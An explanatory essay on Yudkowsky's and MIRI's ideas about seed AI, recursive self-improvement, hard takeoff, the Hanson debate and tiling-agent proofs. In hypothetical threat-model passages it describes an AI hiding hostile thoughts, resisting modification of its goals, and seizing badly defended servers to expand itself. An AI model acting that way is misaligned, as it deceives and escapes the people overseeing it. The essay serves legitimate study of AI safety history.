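# Yudkowsky and MIRI on AI that rewrites its own code, before and after deep learning

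## What was a seed AI, and what did it have to know about its own code?

A seed AI is a hypothetical artificial intelligence that becomes more intelligent by improving its own design. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, had brought the term into use by early 1999. He meant a program that reads its own source code, rewrites it to think better, and uses its improved thinking for the next rewrite. This process, in which improvements make a system better at improving itself further, is called recursive self-improvement. Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, according to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, and the nonprofit has been called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) since 2013. It originally planned to build a seed AI. By MIRI's own account, within about three years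 Yudkowsky had come to see the values of a smarter-than-human AI as a problem in their own right, and most of the institute's research shifted to that problem.

Source code is the text that programmers write to tell a computer what to do. To change how a program orders names, for example, a programmer finds the lines that do the ordering and edits them. Code is readable, in the sense used here, if a reader can identify what its parts are for and change them one by one. That reader may be the program itself. The AI systems that later became powerful are neural networks. Engineers write a fairly short program for a network, mostly instructions for multiplying and adding, but the network's abilities lie in its weights, often billions of numbers, which an automatic training procedure adjusts until the outputs improve. Engineers don't choose the individual weights, and they generally can't tell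 what a weight is for by looking at it.

The idea of runaway machine intelligence is older than seed AI. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, such a machine could design better machines, causing an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind.

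Good, a British mathematician, thought the first ultraintelligent machine would most likely "incorporate vast artificial neural circuitry" and learn through positive and negative reinforcement, so that instructing it would resemble instructing a child. He did not have readable code in mind, and he declined to guess what principles later machines, designed by earlier ones, would use. His argument only requires a machine to be good at designing machines. Yudkowsky added the requirement that it understand its own workings.

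### The definition of 1999

On 24 November 1999, a member of the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people interested in radical technological change, dismissed talk of seed AI as a future enemy of humanity and compared the idea to the evolution of life. In *Re: AI* (1999), Yudkowsky replied that he had invented the term. He described a seed AI as an AI that "understands its own source code" and can rewrite both the code and its own architecture. It redesigns itself to be more intelligent, uses that intelligence to redesign itself again, and continues until it reaches the limits of the available hardware or becomes intelligent enough to create nanotechnology, which would presumably let it make its own hardware.

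His correspondent, Rob Harris, asked how anyone would make a program "understand". Yudkowsky's *Re: seed AI* (1999), two days later, does little more than point to a section of his design notes on representing, noticing, understanding and inventing. Harris had asked about the difficult part of the idea. Some computer viruses rewrite their own code to escape detection, and a seed AI differs from them because it understands the code it rewrites.

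Yudkowsky did not expect a seed AI to understand its own code from the start. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) described one that would be "initially dumber than human" and set 2010 as the target for building it, preferably 2005, to get ahead of nanotechnological weapons. He thought the best existing example was Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that used rules of thumb to improve its own rules of thumb. Read literally, the 1999 definition hardly covers Eurisko, so he seems to have used "seed AI" for a direction of development as much as for a finished machine.

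### A sense for code

Yudkowsky thought people are bad at programming because they have no sense organ for code. He compared a human programmer to a blind painter who has to place a picture pixel by pixel. He proposed giving the AI a "codic cortex" that would process code the way the visual cortex processes what we see.

*What is a codic cortex?* (Yudkowsky, 2000) explains the idea of a codic cortex with a program that plays tic-tac-toe. A human reads the program line by line, works out which lines make choices and which search through possible moves, and reasons from these that the whole program plays the game. Unless the program is very small, the reader soon loses track of the details and starts reasoning about what the code is supposed to do. An AI with a codic cortex would take in all the code at once, together with its larger structures, up to the limits of its working memory. If a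 line used a memory address without first checking that it was valid, the AI would notice the omission as directly as a person sees an edge. Yudkowsky suggested that one way to get this effect was to simulate each line on perhaps a hundred typical or special inputs and a thousand random ones, to get a statistical picture of what the line does.

Yudkowsky had to explain repeatedly that the codic cortex perceives code but does not write it. The AI would first perceive code, then form concepts about it, and then design new code. In *Re: A Spring-Powered Theory of Consciousness* (2000), he answered the complaint that this was too big a leap by saying that the path to an AI that redesigns its source code starts with one that can perceive a single function. In the same message, he said the code should also be readable to its programmers, who should know what they are doing as they write each line.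 Not every layer of the mind would be hand-written, though, and he left open which would be code and which would be trained concepts or learned thoughts.

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky 2001), a near-book-length proposal for giving a self-improving AI benevolent goals, contains the fullest early account of what the AI would do with this access. Besides the codic cortex, Yudkowsky listed self-observation, which would let the AI record one of its modules at work, play the recording back in slow motion, and trace the causes of its own thoughts. The AI could also debug a learned skill deliberately, whereas people have to leave much of their learning to processes they cannot inspect. And it could carry out redesigns that need many changes at once, which evolution cannot do because every intermediate step has to be advantageous. Yudkowsky conceded that this list of abilities was guesswork,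 since nobody had built a seed AI.

He then described the point at which "the cycle is closed". To reach it, the mind has to fully understand its own source code and the reasoning that went into its creation, and be able to invent that reasoning independently. A program listing shows what each part does, but usually not why the programmer chose it over the alternatives, and an AI that lacks those reasons can only tinker. Once it has them, the mind contains its own design. Any gain in intelligence, whether from software or faster hardware, then produces a better design, which produces a better mind.

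A later passage in the same work uses sorting to show how one improvement can help an AI improve itself further. Sorting puts a list in order, and some methods are much faster than others. For a million items, comparing every item with every other takes about half a trillion comparisons, while a good method takes roughly twenty million. If the programmers install the good method, any thinking that relies on sorted lists gets faster, and the AI has time left over to examine the rest of itself.

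Yudkowsky thought it didn't matter that the programmers came up with the change first, because the AI would have made it too if it had been as smart as they were. If they put the slow method back, the AI will switch to the fast one again when it notices. If they also delete its memory of the fast method, it will eventually replace the slow one with the fastest method it can devise. If they delete the sorting function altogether, an AI that can still work will notice the gap and fill it.

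To replace its own sorting algorithm, the AI has to find the code that sorts, recognise what it is for, compare two candidates and swap one for the other without breaking anything else. This depends on the AI being able to read its own code. Sorting is also an easy example, because it has an exact specification and an agreed measure of success, and few parts of a mind have either. Yudkowsky used the example to argue about goals, which he thought would last only if the AI would produce them for itself. This was an early form of the goal-preservation problem that MIRI later studied mathematically.

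### Opaque to itself, opaque to its makers

*Creating Friendly AI* mentions neural networks in its tables of "conservative" assumptions, which are easy to misread. Yudkowsky meant conservative for someone who has to make an AI safe, and he took the word from engineering. The owner of a toll bridge estimates revenue conservatively by assuming half the expected traffic, while the bridge's engineer assumes ten times the expected traffic, most of it fifteen-ton trucks. Yudkowsky argued that the designer of an AI should think like the engineer and plan for the more powerful and less manageable machine.

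A careful designer should not rely on the comfortable assumption that an AI will be made of "self-opaque neural nets". Such an AI would lack the skill to rewrite its goal system or to resist modification, and its programmers could adjust it without giving it reasons. The designer should plan instead for an AI that understands its own goal system and can manipulate it at will. Another comfortable assumption is human-observable cognition, which would let people know for certain that the AI was friendly. It is safer to expect "opaque cognition", where an AI that tried to hide hostile thoughts would probably succeed.

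An AI can be opaque to its makers, to itself, or to both. It is opaque to its makers if they cannot tell from its internals how it reaches its outputs, and opaque to itself if it cannot read those internals well enough to redesign them. Yudkowsky's careful designer prepares for an AI that can read its own internals even though people cannot. Trained networks turned out to be hard to read both for people and for the networks themselves. His warning about hidden cognition has therefore held up, but the self-opaque network, which he had listed as a piece of luck not to count on, became the normal case.

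The tables are planning assumptions, so treating them as forecasts requires care, but Yudkowsky's forecast was similar. In the same work, he wrote that he considered the most likely outcome to be a single seed AI with an extremely rapid takeoff. He also wrote that the theory of AI behind the proposal was not a neural-network theory.

Even a seed AI that began as readable code might not have stayed readable to people. In *Milestones for GISAI*, Yudkowsky (2001) planned for the AI to switch at some stage from the programming language its makers had given it to machine code of its own creation. He expected the work after that to be more like teaching than programming. At about that point, the programmers would presumably have lost the ability to read the AI's internals, though the AI could still read them itself. He insisted that the structure meant to keep the AI friendly had to be complete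 by the time of the switch at the latest.

### Weak and strong self-improvement

Yudkowsky set out the theory most carefully in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), a manuscript published in 2007 in a volume edited by Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin. It defined a seed AI as an AI designed for "self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement". Most of the paper concerns the general intelligence that has to exist first. Yudkowsky described this intelligence as five layers, with code at the bottom, then senses, concepts, thoughts and deliberation.

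Yudkowsky was critical of neural networks in the paper. He called them "generically intelligent" because they can be trained on any problem that small improvements can solve with the computing power available, but he did not consider this general intelligence. He grouped them with search trees and genetic algorithms as stand-alone tools that researchers kept reusing because they were simple to set up, and he blamed the field's failures on the hope that one such principle would turn out to be the essence of intelligence. He thought early networks were comparable to an earthworm's brain at most, though enthusiasts claimed they had the parallel architecture of the human brain.

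Yudkowsky recognized that neural networks tolerate small errors, which makes them easier to train, whereas one flipped bit can crash a hand-written program. But conventional computing had better support for inspecting and tracing its own operation, which a seed AI needs, so he chose it and hoped that design could make up for the difficulty of training. The choice was reasonable for 2002, but he was wrong about which route would lead to capable AI, and he later revised his account.

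The paper's theory of self-improvement depends on the distinction between an improver and the material it improves. In weak self-improvement, the improver stays roughly constant. In human culture, for example, knowledge makes it easier to acquire more knowledge, and growth has been roughly exponential, but the brains doing the work have hardly changed. Human evolution is another example, with natural selection as the fixed improver and genes as the material. In strong self-improvement, the gains improve the improver itself, which makes it better at the next round of work.

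Yudkowsky concluded that, because history offers no example of the strong kind, we cannot predict its speed from the curves of evolution and culture. He thought it might be slower than exponential at first, when the AI is feeble, and faster later.

Strong self-improvement did not require rewriting source code, either. In a 2002 mailing-list exchange, *Re: Seed AI milestones*, Goertzel distinguished a brain that learns with fixed low-level machinery, one that can adjust that machinery, for instance with new neurotransmitters, and one that can rebuild itself molecule by molecule. Yudkowsky counted the first as weak self-improvement and the other two as strong. He thought the second corresponded to an AI that deliberately modifies its cognitive content, and only the third to an AI that modifies its source code.

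How much would the AI have to understand, and when? *Levels of Organization* sets out four epochs of self-understanding:

1. The AI can transform code without changing the method the code carries out. An optimizing compiler, a tool that turns source code into faster machine instructions, already does this, and it understands nothing in any real sense.
2. It can change the method in line with simple beliefs about what the code is for. It would see, for example, what two differently built versions of the same data structure have in common. Yudkowsky considered this beyond the AI of 2002, at least if the AI had to work it out for itself.
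3. It can connect simple measures of mental usefulness, such as how quickly a concept comes up when needed, to particular algorithms. It can then invent and test new algorithms, though they need not be any good.
4. It can draw a continuous line from its abstract idea of intelligence, through its introspective knowledge of its own thinking, down to source code and stored data. It can invent a process that contributes to intelligence in a new way and build it into the whole.

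An AI in the fourth epoch is close to the one described in 2001, which closes the cycle, but Yudkowsky added that its inventions would not automatically be better than what the programmers had already put in place. On his separate scale for who does most of the improving, the programmers stay ahead for a long time, at first because the AI can handle only a few small components and later because they are better at the same work. An entry on LessWrong, the community site that grew out of Yudkowsky's blog posts, defines a seed AI as one that rewrites its source code "without human intervention", a condition that his own schedule put at the end of the process.

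In the *Milestones* message, Yudkowsky used "hard takeoff" for the point when an AI begins a course of self-improvement that needs no significant further human input and does not halt until the AI is well past human intelligence. He warned against using the term for the moment an AI first modifies its own code. The term usually refers to speed, meaning a rise from roughly human ability to far beyond it in hours, weeks or months, too fast for people to respond.

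Whether a climb of that kind continues depends on what *Levels of Organization* calls the ladder question, which is whether an AI on one rung can see enough possible improvements to reach the next. If it can, a small change may lead to a long chain of others. Otherwise, the AI uses up the improvements it can see and stops, as an optimizing compiler does after its first pass. Readable code makes more improvements visible, but it does not determine how far apart the rungs are. Yudkowsky said that nobody knew where open-ended improvement would begin or how fast it would then go. In 2013 he reframed the question as one about the returns on cognitive reinvestment, which means using the output of thinking to get more or better thinking.

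Yudkowsky called recursive self-improvement "a consequence of seed AI, not a cheap way to achieve AI". An AI needs some intelligence before it can help build itself, and a weak AI can understand only small pieces of any complicated system, including itself. He expected a seed AI to start with minor components for which the programmers had supplied a clear measure of success. A sorting function would be a reasonable first task.

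### An AI equal to its builders

The paper's most durable argument starts with a hypothetical AI that people have built and improved until it is roughly their equal. Yudkowsky wrote that it would then be "the height of biological chauvinism" to claim that the AI could never learn to improve its own source code when its human programmers had already done so.

The conclusion mentions source code because he expected the builders to write some, but the reasoning doesn't depend on it. An AI that equals its builders can do what they did, whatever that was. If they understood every line of their program, the AI could understand it too. If they instead chose the data, network layout and training procedure, and ended up with weights none of them could read, the AI could repeat the process and get another set of unreadable weights, without ever looking inside itself. This would be successor-building,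 in which an AI designs and trains a new system and leaves its own weights alone. Good's 1965 argument has the same structure.

An AI could match people at most things and still be poor at AI research, so "equal" has to include the particular skills of that work. The builders are also likely to be a team with money, computers and time for experiments, so one AI does not replace them. On this argument alone, an AI as good as its builders, with the same resources, would improve AI at about the pace they did, at least at first.

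Yudkowsky listed several other sources for the extra speed. Some don't depend on reading code. Chips execute billions of steps a second, while neurons fire at most about 200 times a second. An AI can also add hardware. The human prefrontal cortex took five million years to grow sixfold relative to that of other primates, while computing power that doubles every eighteen months grows sixfold in 3.9 years. Other sources do depend on reading code, especially the codic cortex and the ability to inspect and adjust one's own thinking at the lowest level. Yudkowsky wrote that an AI with a sense for code might beat people at programming without first reaching human-level general intelligence.

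## Which later arguments still depended on readable code?

Between 2008 and about 2015, Yudkowsky and his colleagues worked on how fast an AI could improve itself and how it could keep its goals while doing so. Readable code matters much more for keeping goals than for improving quickly. An AI can become more capable through changes that nobody fully understands, but to show in advance that a change will preserve its goals, it has to know what the change does.

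### The debate with Hanson

In late 2008, Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson in a series of blog posts, which MIRI later published as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Yudkowsky argued that AI would probably "go FOOM", his term for a hard takeoff, and that this would happen inside one AI project rather than across the whole economy.

Yudkowsky's post *Recursive Self-Improvement* relies on much the same distinction as his 2002 paper, between an improver and the material it improves. Designing a better bridge does not improve the engineer's brain. If someone asks an AI for a better method of storing and retrieving memories, that is an ordinary programming problem, but the AI has a memory too. If it finds a method better than its own, it can install the new method in itself.

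Yudkowsky expressed the difference by replacing *y = f(t)*, where progress depends only on time, with *dy/dt = f(y)*, where the rate of progress depends on how much there has been so far. A bondholder who spends the interest collects the same sum every year, while one who uses it to buy more bonds gets exponential growth. He applied this to computer chips, assuming their speed doubled every eighteen months. If the chip designers were running on the chips, the first doubling would take eighteen months, the next nine, and the one after that four and a half. With the intervals continuing to halve, the speed would become infinite after 36 months. Yudkowsky did not think this would happen, because physics limits computation, but the example shows how much feedback can change a growth curve.

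In Yudkowsky's simplest example of strong feedback, the chip designers are uploads, human minds copied into software. They think faster with each new chip, and the feedback works even if they don't understand how their own minds work. He considered this the less interesting part of the subject, because he expected far more from better-designed minds than from faster ones. When he wrote about better design, he assumed access to code. He defined recursive self-improvement in these posts as an AI rewriting its own cognitive algorithms, and contrasted the invention of farming with "directly rewriting your own source code in RAM".

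Yudkowsky thought that a process that improves itself would either level off, as optimizing compilers and Eurisko had done, or improve explosively, which he called "FOOM". An AI would improve at a steady pace that people could follow only if diminishing returns almost exactly cancelled the feedback from self-improvement, which he thought very unlikely.

In *Hard Takeoff*, posted the next day, Yudkowsky wrote that the real FOOM comes when the AI can do AI theory. It would have to be able to rewrite *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard textbook, and not just its own source code. An AI with that research ability could use it to build a successor. Some of the other accelerants he listed required even less self-knowledge. An AI that rented computers, or took over badly defended ones, might expand onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes.

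Self-understanding mattered most in his account of which paths were possible. He allowed that programmers with only partial insight might build a mind that was less intelligent than they were but much faster, and that it might improve itself to the level of a very smart human. The fastest part of the FOOM would come after that, once the mind gained insight into intelligence. He ruled out programmers smoothly pushing an AI that does little self-modification and has no insight into its own workings up to human level, then to the level of a very smart human, then somewhat beyond. If such an AI reached even the level of an average human, he wrote, that would count against him to some degree.

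### What Hanson doubted

Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which plans to improve a set of tools by using them on each other until it can take over the world. The nearest real case he knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. By the early 1970s it had lost most of its funding, and it dispersed without becoming radically productive, even at improving its own tools. Hanson thought this was because most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

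Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's feedback had been too weak. He imagined giving Intel's engineers computers from ten years in the future, in sealed boxes, and guessed that chips would then double in speed every seventeen months instead of eighteen. But if the engineers themselves ran on chips six doublings ahead, they would work 64 times as fast. Weak feedback is a reasonable explanation for Engelbart's failure, but it leaves open whether an AI's feedback would be strong or weak.

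Hanson objected mainly to the mathematics. He argued that in real economies dozens of factors speed each other up, yet the total still usually grows exponentially, with rare jumps to a faster rate. An equation can be made to go to infinity by picking two of these factors and leaving out diminishing returns. He estimated that an AI going from unimportant to world-dominating in a week would have to grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude. Yudkowsky thought this was much too high. He expected some years of work to bring the AI to a critical point, then two to six orders of magnitude of improvement before it could build nanotechnology. He said his argument would hold equally well if a FOOM took two years instead of a week.

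Yudkowsky took the flaws of the human mind as evidence that an AI could go well past human level just by correcting them. Hanson answered that he could tell a car's bumper was too heavy without having any idea how to make a car.

Hanson's doubts apply to readable code as well. In a parody called *Is the City-ularity Near?*, he imagined geniuses who discover a deep theory of cities, design a perfect one and grow rich enough to conquer everyone else. Nobody worries about this, he wrote, because cities work well by getting many details right, and he thought the same was true of minds. If so, an AI could read every line of its own code and still not know which large changes would help, just as a planner with a perfect street map does not know how to double a city's productivity. Yudkowsky believed that intelligence was mostly architecture, and architecture mostly deep insights. On that view,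 a mind that could read its own design could also understand it. The value of readable code therefore depended on how compact intelligence is, which neither of them could measure in 2008 and which, as Hanson rightly said, the equations could not settle.

### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

Five years later, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) tried to restate the dispute so that evidence could settle it. He asked how large the returns on cognitive reinvestment are, and whether an AI can keep reinvesting them. He introduced the idea using the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942.

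When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, which may split other atoms. The multiplication factor *k* is the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows exponentially if it is above 1. On 2 December 1942, Fermi had a neutron-absorbing rod pulled out of a reactor in stages until *k* reached 1.0006. The neutron count then doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reactor down 28 minutes later.

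The pile's reaction grew slowly only because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons came late, from the decay of short-lived fission products. Without them the reaction would have died out, because *k* was only 0.9946 for the "prompt" neutrons, which fission releases immediately. If *k* had been 1.0006 for prompt neutrons alone, the neutron count would have doubled every tenth of a second, and the pile's fourteen doublings would have taken 1.4 seconds instead of 28 minutes. Fermi knew the difference in advance because he understood uranium atoms, and Yudkowsky worried that nobody understands cognitive algorithms nearly so well.

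He applied *k* to AI only as a metaphor, and described three cases.

If *k* is below 1, there is an "intelligence fizzle". Each further gain in performance takes exponentially more work, so reinvestment soon stops paying. The paper represents this by letting *w* units of work return log(*w*). The AI adds the return to its work and gets log(*w* + log(*w*)), then adds that return instead, and so on. With 1,000 units of work and natural logarithms, the successive returns are:

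- log(1,000) = 6.907755
- log(1,000 + 6.907755) = 6.914639
- log(1,000 + 6.914639) = 6.914646

Further rounds do not change the sixth decimal place. At this point on the curve, an extra unit of work adds only about a thousandth of a unit to the return, so each round's gain is about a thousandth of the one before.

An early draft used a different sum. In the comments on Yudkowsky's announcement, *New report*, a reader pointed out that this sum did not converge and asked what units the work was in. The choice of units affects how far the process goes. If each unit of the logarithm is worth 10,000 units of work, the same procedure gives returns of about 69,000, then 112,000, then 116,000, and levels off just below 117,000. This is still a fizzle, because diminishing returns guarantee that the process converges, but the AI ends up with over a hundred times the work it started with.

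If *k* is slightly above 1, the result is an "intelligence combustion", in which AIs do a growing share of the world's mental work and growth speeds up gradually, much as the world economy has grown by reinvesting its output. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, who had predicted an economy with a doubling time between a month and a year.

The "intelligence explosion" requires *k* to be well above 1 for prompt returns. A return is prompt if the AI can reinvest it quickly, without waiting for a new chip factory. Examples include better software and rented or stolen time on existing servers. The delay matters so much because returns compound. A gain of a tenth of a percent every hour, if it can be repeated all year, multiplies capability more than 6,300-fold, which is far more than a single investment that multiplies it a hundredfold in a year.

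Yudkowsky cited human evolution as evidence against the fizzle. Evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so natural selection does not seem to have met steeply diminishing returns. Computer chess showed that software could also be improved a great deal. Deep Blue was rated about 2,700 at 11.8 billion operations a second, while the later program Deep Rybka 3 reached 3,202 at 2.4 billion. These examples count against a general law that every gain needs exponentially more resources. They are weaker evidence about AI research, since Yudkowsky himself thought the difficulty curves for evolution, human engineers and AIs were almost certainly different.

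### How much of the 2013 argument needed code

The paper uses a much broader notion of self-improvement than the 2008 posts. It counts anything that increases the total problem-solving ability in the system, whether the AI rewrites its own code, writes a successor or an entirely new AI, builds a better chip factory, or earns money to buy server time. An AI that cannot read its own weights can therefore still self-improve by building a successor.

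In a footnote to the same passage, Yudkowsky kept part of the older view. He expected deliberately designed minds to be easier to improve than biological brains, which he described as "undocumented spaghetti code" that takes great medical ingenuity to read, let alone edit. A trained network falls between the two, because it is undocumented, like a brain, but engineers can copy it exactly and change any number in it. The footnote explains why he concentrated on machines, but the definition of self-improvement does not depend on it.

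In Yudkowsky's account, a hard takeoff also doesn't require an AI to understand itself. It could begin with a breakthrough that lets an AI understand and redesign more of its own algorithms. But it might also begin in a "soup" of self-modifying programs subject to some test of fitness, or when someone with money runs algorithms that scale tolerably well on an unprecedented amount of computing power.

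He also did not assume that the AI would need great intelligence. Natural selection produced human minds without foresight or any model of what it was doing, though it may have taken 10³⁰ to 10⁴⁰ organisms. An AI could be a worse designer than human computer scientists and make up for it by trying far more designs. Yudkowsky's upper bound was an AI equivalent of the mathematician John von Neumann that could explore computer science faster and more widely than any previous designer. His median guess was somewhere between an improved optimizing compiler and that AI. But he allowed that an AI might contribute little to its own improvement until it could do computer science at a human level, so people would have to do the work until then.

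By 2013 the argument for rapid improvement no longer needed readable code, but readable code would still have made the improvement faster. A program that can edit a line of its own code benefits almost immediately. If it has to build a whole new system for each improvement, the delay depends on how long that takes.

### Proofs that survive a rewrite

The argument about goals was more demanding. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2010), Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues wrote that an AI might have to make a million consecutive changes to its code without a catastrophic one. If each change independently had a one-in-a-million chance of corrupting the AI's goals, the chance that all million would be harmless would be only about 37 percent. Testing can't easily show that the risk per change is below one in a million, which is why a proof was attractive.

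Yudkowsky and MIRI thought it might be possible to prove things about an AI because its code runs on a chip, which is almost perfectly deterministic. Nobody could have proved that the chess program Deep Blue would beat Garry Kasparov, because the result also depended on how Kasparov played. But someone who inspected the program could establish that it searched for winning positions rather than losing ones. In the same way, they hoped to guarantee what an AI was trying to do, including how it would rewrite itself, without guaranteeing that it would succeed.

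An AI would usually have its own reasons to preserve its goals. Yudkowsky and colleagues compared it to Gandhi, who would refuse a pill he knew would make him want to kill people. The comparison assumes that Gandhi knows what the pill does. An AI that cannot predict the effect of a modification may damage its goals by accident.

Yudkowsky never claimed that a FOOM required such proofs. In the 2008 debate, he described the default case as an AI built with shallow insight that improves itself haphazardly. Its values may drift until it is smart enough to guarantee its own modifications, and then its values freeze. A careful project would choose to require verification, and the 2013 paper warned that this would probably put the project at a serious disadvantage, because its AI would have to wait for proofs that less careful competitors did without.

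Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, studied whether the proofs could work even in principle. They called an agent "tiling" if it will approve the construction of agents very similar to itself, with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. Rewriting oneself and building a successor are the same problem here, since in both cases the present agent has to approve the next one. In its simplest form, the problem arises as follows:

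1. An agent takes an action only if it can prove, in a formal system of logic T, that the action achieves its goal.
2. It considers building a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same system T. The successor will face situations that the first agent cannot foresee, so the first agent can't check its actions one at a time. It needs a general proof that whatever the successor does will achieve the goal.
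3. From the successor's design, the first agent can prove that the successor will act only if T proves that the action achieves the goal.
4. To finish, it has to get from "T proves that the action achieves the goal" to "the action achieves the goal". For this it needs T to prove that T's own proofs on the subject are correct.

Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, blocks the last step. By this theorem, a system like T can prove "if T proves S, then S is true" only when T already proves S. The first agent can therefore trust the successor's proof about an action only if it can already prove the same thing on its own, which building the successor was meant to avoid. If T could prove this for every S, it would prove every statement, including false ones.

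The first agent could use a stronger system, T plus the assumption that whatever T proves is true, which would let it trust a successor that uses T. But that successor would have to choose a still weaker system for its own successor, so each generation loses a level of logical strength. An AI that started with a hundred levels could approve a hundred generations, far short of a million changes. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around parts of the obstacle, but they did not regard the problem as solved.

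Step 3 depends on readable code, because there the first agent learns from its successor's design what rule the successor follows. The mathematics assumes that this is possible, and the proof still fails at step 4, so readable code was necessary for this approach but not sufficient. With a trained network, the approach fails earlier, because nobody can point to a part of the weights that amounts to "act only if the action achieves the goal". A proof therefore has no rule to start from, even though the network's arithmetic is about as deterministic as any other program's and anyone with the weights can write it down exactly. Building a successor instead of editing oneself gets around unreadable weights in the argument about speed, but it does not help here, because the agent still has to know what its successor is trying to do.

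An agent's trust in its successors could also rest on probabilistic reasoning instead of formal proof. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that Löb's obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, though Armstrong did not show that such agents would tile. The paper sketches basic tiling results for agents that choose whichever action has the highest expected value by their own goals. These agents no longer need certainty about their successors, but they still follow a decision rule that a mathematician has written down.

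## What did Yudkowsky and MIRI change once AI came from trained networks?

Yudkowsky once thought AI would have to help improve itself before it could advance quickly. Trained networks advanced quickly without doing so, and he gave up that idea between 2017 and 2022. He still claimed that an AI well past human level would improve itself explosively. Trained networks were also unreadable, which had blocked the proofs MIRI was looking for, and he came to see this as one of the main reasons to expect disaster.

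### AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, presented AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. An earlier version used one neural network to suggest moves and another to judge positions, and was first trained on games between human experts. AlphaGo Zero used a single network for both and started with only the rules.

The program learned by playing against itself. Before each move it looked ahead through possible continuations and usually found a better move than the network's first choice. Training then adjusted the network to favour that move from the start, so later searches began with better suggestions. After three days the program played at a superhuman level.

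In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side of the argument with Hanson. Hanson had expected accumulated knowledge and the many specialised components built by different companies to keep any one project from getting far ahead. AlphaGo Zero used none of the Go theory that humans had developed over centuries and played better as a result, and one laboratory had built it with a fairly simple design. In about two years, Go programs went from never having come close to beating a professional to being far stronger than any human. Yudkowsky concluded that "you don't even need self-improvement to get things that look like FOOM". He admitted that he would not have predicted AlphaGo and had lost money betting against the speed of its progress.

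DeepMind's engineers wrote the program's learning procedure, and the program never changed it, so the training loop was only a little like self-improvement. Yudkowsky's 2002 classification would put it in the weak category, along with a brain that learns using fixed machinery.

Go is also unusually easy to practise because the rules are exact, a game takes very little time or computing power, and every game ends with a clear result. Yudkowsky acknowledged that Go is a closed system, but answered that people with the same rules had still needed centuries to learn what the program learned in three days. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks AI can't go beyond human knowledge. It is less relevant to AI research, where an experiment may take weeks and a great deal of computing power.

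In the essay, Yudkowsky placed the result on a spectrum between Hanson's views and his own, and said that reality had turned out more extreme than he was. That is fair about speed, but the spectrum leaves out how people would come to build capable AI, and on that question the result counted against him. In 2002 he had thought that designers would need a theory of intelligence, and he had dismissed neural networks as generic tools. DeepMind's engineers needed a good way to train a network, but they did not need to understand what it had learned.

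### The "foreseeable mistake"

In late 2021 MIRI published transcripts of chats in which Yudkowsky discussed AI with other researchers. In one from early September, an anonymous participant asked how likely a hard takeoff was. Yudkowsky answered that he had been unpleasantly surprised by how simple a system could be and still generalise, and by how fast such systems improved with more computing power. He could now imagine people scaling a system to human level or somewhat beyond without recursive self-improvement or the other "old tricks" he had once considered necessary. He therefore thought it more plausible that AI would stay at interesting levels short of superintelligence for a while before a FOOM began, though he wasn't sure this would help anyone.

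He did not extend the concession to AIs far above human level. He suspected that he himself would FOOM if he could back up, branch and edit his own mind. He also doubted that an AI could be well above humans in every respect yet unable to find plenty of improvements in "its own code". Another participant thought these improvements might be marginal, since current learning algorithms could already be close to the best possible.

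For a trained network, "its own code" could mean the training program, which an AI can read as easily as an engineer can, or the weights, which neither can read. Yudkowsky did not say which he meant. If an AI improves only the training program, it has to train a successor to get a smarter AI.

Around the same time, Yudkowsky began a series of conversations with Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher. In the first, they discussed GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had released in 2020. Yudkowsky said that GPT-3 contradicted Hanson's expectation that AI would need separate training in many domains. GPT-3 also generalised more widely, with a simpler design, than Yudkowsky himself had argued it should. Yet he described it as a mass of memorised shallow patterns. He suspected that adding more layers would not be enough to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with the breadth of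 human intelligence.

In the second conversation, Ngo said he thought Yudkowsky's early writing had concentrated on a powerful abstraction, optimisation applied to itself, and had neglected how messy such abstractions become in the real world. Yudkowsky agreed that something had gone wrong but disagreed about what. He compared his mistake to that of a start-up whose founders worry about serving a million users and then fail because they can't hire enough programmers, even though their ideas about serving a million users may have been sound. He said he had focused on the most interesting way for AI to advance, which was also his strongest argument against Hanson. He had missed that Hanson's objections could fail earlier, for the boring reason that someone could use 10,000 specialised chips on a problem and make progress.

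This was his "foreseeable mistake", and he partly blamed his audience. So many people had readily agreed with Hanson that he focused on persuading them and thought too little about how reality might be more extreme than his own position. He still thought the argument about self-improvement was true, but that other things were also true and happened first.

Ngo replied that the argument had an unstated premise, that nothing else would make self-improvement less relevant. With that premise included, he said, the argument was incorrect, rather than correct but about the wrong subject. Yudkowsky accepted this and added that people should learn to state such premises explicitly. But he disagreed with Ngo that people should doubt his other abstractions because an unexpected development had made one of them less relevant. Ngo's logical point seems right to me, but how much it should lower anyone's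 confidence depends on whether Yudkowsky's other arguments have similar gaps.

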